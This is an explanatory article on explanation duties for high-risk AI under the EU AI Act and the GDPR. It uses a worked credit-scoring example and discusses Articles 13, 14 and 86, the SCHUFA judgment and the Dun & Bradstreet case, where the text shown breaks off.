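# Explainability duties for high-risk AI in EU law: explaining decisions and explaining models

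## What is the difference between explaining a decision and explaining a model?

Explainability duties are legal obligations to tell people how an AI system works or why it led to a particular decision. In the European Union, most of these duties are in two laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or parts of the regulated products listed in Annex I. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data and includes rules on automated decisions about individuals.

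"Explanation" can mean many things. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) lists what a lender might disclose when it has to explain the "logic" of a credit assessment. The lender could say only that it used an AI system, or describe how the system fits into its whole process. It could name the data, describe their effect on the output in general or in this one case, identify the algorithm, or provide the full formulae. Some of these disclosures concern a single output, some concern how the model behaves for everyone, and some concern the process around the model. A person can have a complete explanation of one of these and know almost nothing about the others.

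### A lender's formula

A lender scores loan applicants as follows:

*score = income in thousands of euros + 10 × years in the current job (at most three) − 15 × missed payments*

A lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 euros, has spent two years in her job and has missed one payment. Her score is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45, so the lender refuses her.

The formula and the threshold together form a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all the cases it may be used on and contains nothing about the applicant herself. Anyone who has them can score any applicant and work out that a missed payment lowers the score by as much as 15,000 euros of income raises it, and that a fourth year in the job does not change it.

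A local explanation accounts for one output in one case. One common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods, produce such figures for far more complicated models. Calculating the shares requires a baseline to compare the applicant with, which here is an average applicant who scores 50.

| | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
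|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −9 |
| Score | 45 | 50 | −5 |

The missed payment pulled her below the average, and her income made up for a little of it. Her two years in the job are worth 20 points, but they show up as zero because the average applicant also has two years.

The other common form is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have produced a different result. For this applicant, at least three changes would each have reversed the refusal on their own. She would have scored 60 with no missed payment, 55 with a third year in the job, and exactly 50 with an income of 45,000 euros.

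All three statements are true, but they serve different purposes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a better future decision, from contesting, which aims to get a past decision revoked. The statement about a third year in the job offers the simplest recourse, since she only has to wait. The statement about the missed payment doesn't help her plan, because she can't change the past, but she needs it to contest the decision if she never missed a payment. If the lender sends her only the statement about income, it has told her the truth, but she may never learn that her file records a missed payment.

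### What surrounds the model

So far, the model has produced only the number 45. An algorithm yields a prediction rather than a "decision", as *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) puts it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the step from prediction to decision. Let x̃ be the facts the decision maker has on file about a person, p̂(x̃) the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and τ a threshold. The decision maker approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ and otherwise refuses it. The threshold reflects how many mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals the decision maker will tolerate, and the paper treats setting it as an ethical choice. In the example, a threshold below 45 would have got the applicant her loan with the same model and the same data.

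The decision procedure is the whole process that leads to a decision, including the data, model, thresholds, rules and human judgement. Explaining it is different from explaining the model or the decision alone. The AI Act's right to an explanation, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers both the part that the AI system played in this procedure and the main points of the decision itself.

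Much of what the applicant might want to dispute lies in this procedure, which the explanations above do not cover. They all take as given the 1 recorded under "missed payments" in the lender's file, whether or not it is correct. Huang and Grote describe a woman, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a high debt-to-income ratio that is really the result of a clerical error, a wrong formula or stale data. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio and she then worked out her own. They point out that the bank could much more easily ask her whether its record is right. Freiesleben et al. add the case of public records that belong to somebody else with the same name. Such an error in the lender's file would determine the outcome for the applicant, because the correct score would be 60.

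The formula also doesn't show whether the score predicts default. The weights might come from a careful study of past loans or from a manager's hunch, and the arithmetic would look the same. Checking would require the repayment records of earlier borrowers. Huang and Grote treat this as part of justifying the use of a model at all, which depends on the model's track record across the whole population. They think ordinary applicants cannot reasonably be expected to check that themselves.

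*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), an early paper on the GDPR, proposed that any adequate explanation should at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that one could answer whether the model is more or less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. The lender's formula shows this relation exactly, but that isn't enough to answer the question about minority applicants. The formula doesn't use ethnicity, but recent migrants have had less time to build up years in one job and may lose up to 30 points for it. Someone has to compare outcomes by group to find out whether they do worse overall.

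Whether the threshold of 50 is lawful is another type of question, because the answer depends on reasons and legal rules. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws the usual distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. It also notes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the decision maker never recorded. Górski proposes reading the legal right to explanation as including justification, arguing that consumers can do little with technical detail alone, though the word "justification" does not occur in Article 86.

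SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, introduced a score in 2026 that is close to the invented lender's. It has twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA promises that people will be able to calculate it from their own data "without any statistical expertise". According to the law firm PwC Legal, a consumer with no payment disruption gets 264 points for that criterion, and one who has just resolved a disruption gets 100. The scoring scheme is a readable global explanation, and local explanations follow from it by subtraction. For example, a disruption that has just been resolved initially lowers the score by 164 points.

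People still complained after SCHUFA published its formula. A report by the German consumer federation, vzbv (2026), quotes a person whose rating had dropped to "good" although they could see no change for the worse, and who found this neither transparent nor justified. Knowing the formula had not given them a reason for the drop. A problem with the procedure then emerged in September. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarised findings by the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published one, including a separate score for mortgages. Companies can also get additional creditworthiness data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which reports that SCHUFA rejects the criticism. The published formula may well be a full and honest explanation of the published score,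 but a mortgage applicant cannot learn from it which score the bank looked at or where the bank set its cutoff.

### When nobody can read the formula

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its actual calculation. Górski counts logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as interpretable, but only for someone with the training. With an interpretable model, the gap between local and global explanation is small. The table of attributions follows from the formula by subtraction, and the applicant can work out part of the formula from the table. Suppose she knows only that the lender adds up points at a fixed rate for each input. She has 0.6 more missed payments than the average and loses 9 points, so each missed payment deducts 15 points. She earns 4,000 euros more than the average and gains 4 points, so each additional thousand euros adds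 1 point. She can't work out the rate for the job input, because she does not differ from the average there.

This works because the formula is additive, so each input's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP attributions match the behaviour of additive models exactly. The cap at three years doesn't change this, because it involves only one input.

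If the lender switches to a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, or to a neural network, nobody can read off what the model does. The lender must then rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training and which simplifies the model to make it readable. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates the original well over some region of possible inputs. The region is every case on which the original is meant to run for a global explanation, and the set of cases within a given distance of one person for a local one. The lender's points formula is simple enough to serve as its own explanation over any region. With a random forest, a local explanation may be accurate for applicants very similar to one person but wrong for slightly different ones, and a simple explanation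 that covers everybody may be wrong about that person. In a mild example from Górski, income might carry half the weight in a model overall, yet credit history might decide a particular case.

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, is therefore important. It does not depend on the model's quality. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias as faithful. Faithfulness is hardly an issue with an interpretable model, because people can read its calculation directly. Somebody has to check whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful, and the applicant cannot do this.

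Even a correct explanation can mislead an applicant about whether a later application will succeed. Günther and his co-authors imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a larger balance would also be enough and that being 34 by then will make no difference. Such assumptions are safe under the invented lender's formula, where an income of 46,000 euros is enough if 45,000 is, and age is not a factor. Under a random forest, either assumption can fail, even though the bank's statement was true at the time.

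Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) support this worry with a proof in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask how much an explanation tells someone about a model beyond what she learns from the prediction. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible, remove those that would have given her a different prediction, and then remove those that would have given her a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step narrows down how the remaining models could classify a random sample of other cases. When the possible models include decision trees of any depth, SHAP values are not informative in this sense. Neither are counterfactuals if the recipient knows only that the model is some differentiable function, roughly one without jumps or kinks. The same methods become informative once there is a limit on the depth of the trees or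 on how fast the output can change.

The result limits what a person can infer from her explanation about anyone else, or about herself with different data, but it does not make the explanation false for her. A lender can partly address this limit by telling her how far the explanation holds. Still, the result means that local explanations are most informative for models that people could almost have understood directly.

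### Who asks what

The parties who need explanations want to know different things. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells the scoring model and a bank uses it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model for its own use is both. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The GDPR adds the role of controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. In this example, the controller is normally the bank.

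A provider has to ask how the model behaves across all the cases it may meet, and where it goes wrong. A deployer, such as a bank, asks what a particular output means and whether to rely on it in that case. As data controller, the bank must also ask which personal data it used, by what logic, and with what consequences for the person. The affected person wants to know why the bank refused her, whether the refusal was right, and what she can do now. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks that people like her be told the system's purpose and the specific data used, and be given enough information to recognise a violation of their rights.

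Sovrano and his co-authors match the AI Act's provisions to technical methods, classifying the provider's technical documentation under global explanation, the affected person's right under local explanation, and the information providers give deployers under both. This is a reasonable guide to choosing software, but it only partly fits Article 86, which also covers the system's role in the decision-making procedure. That role is not a property of any single output, so a local explanation does not capture it.

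No single party necessarily has all the information. The software company knows that the model deducts 15 points for a missed payment, but not whether this applicant missed one. The bank has her file and set the threshold, but may not know where the 15 came from. Górski remarks that firms which share responsibility for a model may know little about the parts outside their own area, because of poor communication or trade secrets. People who want to understand and challenge a decision also depend for their information on companies with commercial reasons to disclose as little as they can, a conflict of interest that Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, finds throughout the legal literature.

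## What does the AI Act require, from whom and from when?

Five provisions of the AI Act deal with explanation in some form. Their order matches the path of the information, from the company that builds a system, through the authorities and the organisation that uses it, to the affected person. Four do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

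Credit scoring is a high-risk use, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but the scoring model that the software company sells to the bank must also be an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, includes the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A model trained on past loans does this, but a points formula that a manager wrote by hand may well not. None of the five provisions would then cover the formula, even if much depended on the score.

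| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What it describes | Start for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and assessment bodies | The model, its data and its tests | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | The model and its outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Provider, with the deployer supplying the staff | The people who oversee the system | The model's limits, its outputs and the power to override them | 2 December 2027 |
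| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Everyone subject to the system's use | Only the fact that the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | The decision procedure and the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |

### Documentation for the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation. National authorities and "notified bodies", organisations that check certain systems before sale, must be able to use it to assess whether the system complies with the Act. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

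The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The software company would have to describe the general logic of the scoring system and its algorithms, what the system optimises for, and the key design choices and the reasons for them. It would also have to record where the training data came from and how it selected them, and include signed test reports and the metrics it used to measure accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts".

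All of this concerns the model, and much of it is justification. The test reports should show whether the score predicts default and whether recent migrants do worse under it, which the lender's formula could not show. But the accuracy figures for specific groups, which Annex IV requires, might not reveal a problem, because a model can be equally accurate for migrants and for everyone else while the bank refuses far more of the migrants.

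The annex requires the provider to describe "the relevance of the different parameters", a phrase that is harder to apply than it looks. Engineers use "parameters" to mean the numbers that training adjusts, and so does the Act's definition of training data. A large neural network has millions of them, and nobody can state the relevance of each. The drafters more probably meant inputs or criteria, such as income and missed payments. If so, a provider could comply by showing how much each input matters overall, without fully explaining the calculation.

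Annex IV does not require an explanation of any individual case, and Article 11 gives the applicant no access to the file. However, the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, where they need it for their work. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore learn more by going to an equality body than by asking the bank.

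### Instructions for the deployer

Under Article 13(1), the software company must build the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under the rest of the article, the company must supply instructions for use, which cover matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and when it may go wrong.

Two items in these instructions come closest to explanation. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". For the scoring model, this might be a note that the software displays SHAP values beside each score. Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output. This might be a table showing how many past borrowers with a score of 45 repaid their loans. Both items begin with "where applicable", so a provider whose system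 has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe under the first. The second would be harder to avoid, because the design duty already requires that deployers be able to interpret the output.

aai-institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, describes explainability techniques as practices that can help a provider comply with Article 13(1) and both of these items. Treating them as helpful rather than required seems right, because a provider might also comply by using an interpretable model, without computing feature attributions.

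Article 13(1) ties the required type and degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The bank's duty to explain its decision to the applicant is outside that section, in Article 86. On this wording, Article 13(1) does not require the software company to design its model so that the bank can explain a refusal. The bank could argue that it is not using a score "appropriately" if it can't explain the decisions it bases on that score, and a court might agree. A cautious bank would include this design requirement in its purchase contract.

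Under Article 13 of the AI Act, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the information goes to deployers. The applicant is not a deployer, so people are mistaken when they cite the article, as they sometimes do, as the source of an individual's right to an explanation. The confusion is understandable because Article 13 of the GDPR does concern information for the people whose data a company collects.

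No article sets a threshold for "sufficiently transparent", whether as a number, a test or a required method. The word "explainability" appears in recital 27, as part of what transparency means, but not in Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86, or in Annex IV. "Explainable" appears in recital 59, which concerns the rights of people facing AI in law enforcement. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own. Technical standards may eventually make the transparency requirement more definite.

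### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the software company to design the scoring model so that the people who work with it can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under Article 26(2), the bank must choose staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

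Some of what Article 14 requires depends on explanation. A loan officer needs an explanation of the model as a whole to know its limits, and some explanation of the output to interpret a score of 45. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", but does not make clear whether this means available in the product or in the industry. If it means in the product, a provider that supplies no tools can hardly be faulted under this wording.

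The power to override an output comes from the decision procedure. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's missed payment is a clerical error still needs permission to approve the loan, and an explanation of the model can't give her that. The Act also has a safeguard that works without any explanation. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

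The provision on automation bias looks weak because a provider can warn the loan officer about the bias but does not control her workload or how her manager reacts when she overrules the software. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. They argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it.

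### Telling people that a system is in use

The applicant first appears in Article 26(11). According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to its use. This duty covers successful applicants as well as refused ones. One sentence on the bank's application form might be enough. The bank does not have to name the supplier, describe the model or state how much the score counts.

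Article 26(11) does not specify when this notice must be given either. The rule for workplaces is stricter, because an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system.

The notice matters because someone who does not know about the scoring model has no reason to ask for an explanation of its role. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs under the rules for financial services. Article 86 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, so if a rejected job applicant asks after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the record of her score.

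### What Article 86 gives the affected person

Only Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation. The right applies to "any affected person subject to a decision", so that person need not be a consumer or an EU citizen. Article 2 extends the Act to affected persons located in the Union.

The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. This wording does not exclude decisions by a human who uses the output, but it is less clear how much the output has to count. Recital 171, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* page, uses the phrase "based mainly upon". The word "mainly" is not in the article, although a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, and BEUC both include it when describing the right. The difference would matter if a loan officer weighed the score against an interview and a business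 plan, because she might then refuse the loan on the basis of the score without relying mainly on it. A recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks, but a court may use it to interpret "on the basis of", so the narrower reading remains a real possibility.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems "listed in Annex III", other than those under point 2. Steptoe's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI* (2024) notes that point 2 covers critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and electricity supply. The right also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. Suppose a doctor decides against an operation because of the output of AI in a medical device. The provider owes the hospital instructions for use under Article 13, but the patient has no claim to an explanation under Article 86 unless the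 system also has an Annex III use.

The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and "they consider" those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is what the person considers harmful, a loan applicant does not have to prove discrimination to get the information that might reveal it. The bank could still object that refusing a loan affects only her finances and not a fundamental right. BEUC answers that consumer protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU Charter. This is optimistic, because the Charter's provision on consumers is a commitment about EU policies and gives individuals no claim against a bank. An applicant would have a stronger argument if she relied on non-discrimination or the protection of her personal data.

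If she meets these conditions, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things from the bank. The first is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure. The bank would have to tell her that software scored her application, whether every score below 50 leads to refusal or an officer decides after seeing the score, and presumably whether anyone could have overruled the result.

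The bank must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". These could be the facts it relied on, its criteria or its reasons. They are elements of the decision rather than of the model, so the bank does not have to hand over its formula. Read very literally, the phrase does not even require the bank to explain the score. If the bank writes, "Our software gave you 45 points, and we require 50," it has described the system's role, and it could argue that the decision had no other elements because it only compared two numbers.

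According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This letter does not give her that basis, because it leaves out the missed payment. The term "main elements" is therefore better read as including at least the inputs that drove the score. Article 86 does not mention technical explanation methods, but a bank that relies on an opaque model will have trouble identifying those inputs without one.

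BEUC reads Article 86 broadly. It wants explanations to help consumers detect a lack of effective oversight, biased data or an improperly validated model, so that they can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Recital 171 supports this aim, but the wording of Article 86 hardly covers the information BEUC wants explanations to include. Validation results concern the model, and the Act puts them in a file that the provider keeps for the authorities and that the bank using the system may never have seen. BEUC also asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without waiting for a request and, if they refused to explain, would give reasons within a short deadline. Article 86 itself sets no deadline for an answer.

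Article 86(2) removes the right where EU law, or national law that complies with it, provides for an exception or restriction. The article does not list these exceptions. Secrecy rules for police work probably qualify, because Annex III includes uses in law enforcement. The article does not mention trade secrets, so a bank that wanted to withhold information to protect them would need to rely on another law. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, above all in the GDPR.

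### Systems that leave the high-risk class

Not every system with an Annex III use is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts those that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. On the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the exemption is open to a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
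- It improves the result of a completed human activity.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the scoring model cannot use the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers credit scoring because it includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

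The same bank might also use a tool that copies incomes from scanned payslips into loan files. If Annex III covers the tool at all, its provider could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If the tool misreads an income of 45,000 euros as 40,000, the points formula in the earlier example gives the applicant a score of 45 instead of 50, and the bank refuses her. She can catch the error if the bank's explanation states the income it used, but not from a description of the scoring model. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that the payslip tool exists.

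The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt. It must document the assessment before sale, register the system in the EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The EU's July amendment shortened the registration entry but kept these duties. When Parliament adopted its version of the Act in 2023, Ursula Pachl, then deputy director general of BEUC, regretted that businesses could decide whether their own systems were high-risk and so escape the main rules (Fortune, *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, 2023). The profiling rule in the final Act limits this self-assessment, but her point still holds for systems outside that rule. A provider that wrongly exempts its system also deprives the affected person, who has no part in the assessment, of the claim to be informed and to receive an explanation.

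Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission did not publish its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment until May.

### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal set requirements for providers but gave individuals no right to an explanation. BEUC campaigned for one and counts Article 86 as a success. When Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, Pachl welcomed the new rights for consumers, especially the right to know that a high-risk system will make a decision about them. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached an informal agreement in December 2023, and Parliament formally adopted the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to europeansources.info.

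The wording changed again late in the process, from a right "to request" an explanation, in the recital of the text that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, to a right "to obtain" one in the final Act. People can request an explanation from a bank without any legal right to do so, but a right to obtain one makes it illegal for the bank to ignore the request.

The drafters first designed the provider's duties in Article 13 around what deployers need. They added the individual's right to an explanation in Article 86 later, and did not extend the provider's duties to match. This probably explains why the two articles are so loosely connected.

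### What applies now

The European Union's amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 11, 13, 14 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products. The legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) points out that Annex III stays the same in substance.

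The later date changes little for machinery, because the amendment moved it into Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Articles 11, 13 and 14 are not among them. The EU's machinery rules are to include equivalent requirements.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That is still the general starting date in the amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, and none of the exceptions covers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) likewise notes that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. Consumers may well expect to use the right, since Austria's social affairs ministry gave them the 2 August 2026 date before the amendment, in its manual *Enlightenment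 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025).

It is doubtful that anyone can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 makes those systems high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, that article starts to apply to them only on 2 December 2027. A credit applicant could argue that the right already applies, because credit scoring is on the Annex III list today and the list identifies the systems well enough. But the exemptions in Article 6(3) do not apply yet either, so on that reading Article 86 would cover more systems now than after that date. Legislators who wanted to postpone the high-risk rules are unlikely to have intended this.

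Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. As amended, it makes the Act apply to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Any scoring model a bank uses today was on the market before 2 December 2027, so on this wording the bank does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The amendment's recital 39 presents the rule as extra time for providers, and a court might confine it to the requirements for providers, although the article itself contains no such limit.

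The same rule will matter long after 2027. Under Recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the date may keep selling the same type and model, as long as the design stays unchanged. A bank could therefore buy such a scoring model in 2029 and use it to refuse an applicant, who would apparently have no right under Article 86. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The nearest term the Act defines is "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It is unclear whether retraining the model on a new year's loans would qualify. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

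An applicant whose bank refuses her credit in December 2026 can therefore expect little from the AI Act. The Act does not yet require the bank to tell her that it used a scoring model, and the bank has good arguments that Article 86 does not require it to explain the refusal. For now, her best chance of getting an explanation is under the GDPR.

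## What explanation does the GDPR give a person about an automated decision?

Lawyers derive a "right to explanation" from Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 and recital 71 of the GDPR, although no article has that title. The right covers solely automated decisions, which a controller makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An example is a bank's refusal of every applicant who scores below 50 points, without anyone looking at the file.

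Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. That list doesn't include an explanation. Only recital 71, which isn't binding, mentions "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

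The other three articles cover what the person must be told. Under Article 13, a lender that collects data from an applicant must tell her at the time whether it makes solely automated decisions. If it does, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of such decisions for her. Article 14 requires the same information from a company that gets its data from a source other than the applicant, as credit agencies do. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the phrase, but the applicant has to ask for the information, which she can do after a refusal.

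### Information about the system or about the decision

The 2016 paper *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* said that people would be able to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, traces their argument to the similar wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15. When a lender gives notice under Article 13, it hasn't decided anything yet, so it can only describe how its system works in general. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, an applicant who requests information after being refused gets the same general description. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also pointed out that the legislators had put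 the word "explanation" in a recital and left it out of Article 22(3).

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it. They argued that, at a minimum, she must be able to use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision.

This dispute was largely about global and local explanation. On the narrow reading, the invented lender could tell the refused applicant that it scores income, years in the job and missed payments, and that missed payments count against people, but it would not have to tell her that a missed payment in her own file led to the refusal. On the broad reading, it would have to tell her this too, because she can't contest an entry she doesn't know about.

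The difference would almost disappear if the lender published its whole formula, but nobody read "general information" as requiring that. The dispute therefore mattered most for models that were secret or impossible to interpret, and lenders used many of both kinds.

### Who owes the explanation when the score comes from elsewhere

Before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled this question, it had to deal with the problem that banks often buy their credit scores from someone else. The bank makes the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the credit agency, which does know, can say that it decides nothing.

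SCHUFA took this position in the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which elements it had taken into account and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. The data protection authority of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

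According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is a solely automated decision, and the agency that calculates it must comply with Article 22. The Court's stated practical reason was that, on any other reading, OQ could not get the information from SCHUFA, which would not be making the decision, or from the bank, which generally doesn't have it.

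Under the judgment, Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle that applies without anyone having to invoke it. A credit agency's score that determines the lender's decision is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, however well the agency explains it. The CJEU left it to the German court to examine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, about which that court had "serious doubts". The CJEU also didn't presume that SCHUFA scores always determine banks' decisions. National courts have to establish this case by case, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out.

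Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty to explain on the deployer, here the bank, while the SCHUFA judgment puts the GDPR duty on the party that calculates the score. That party has the information needed to explain it. But if a software company only sells the bank a scoring model and the bank runs it on its own applicants, the bank is the controller of their data. The bank must then give the explanation, even if the supplier never told it how the model works.

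### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered the question that Wachter, Selbst and their co-authors had debated. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her automatically, and the operator told her that her creditworthiness was insufficient.

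CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets, it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score was produced.

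That decision became final, but the company sent nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. CK sued the city, and Vienna's administrative court now had to work out what exactly the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
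- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

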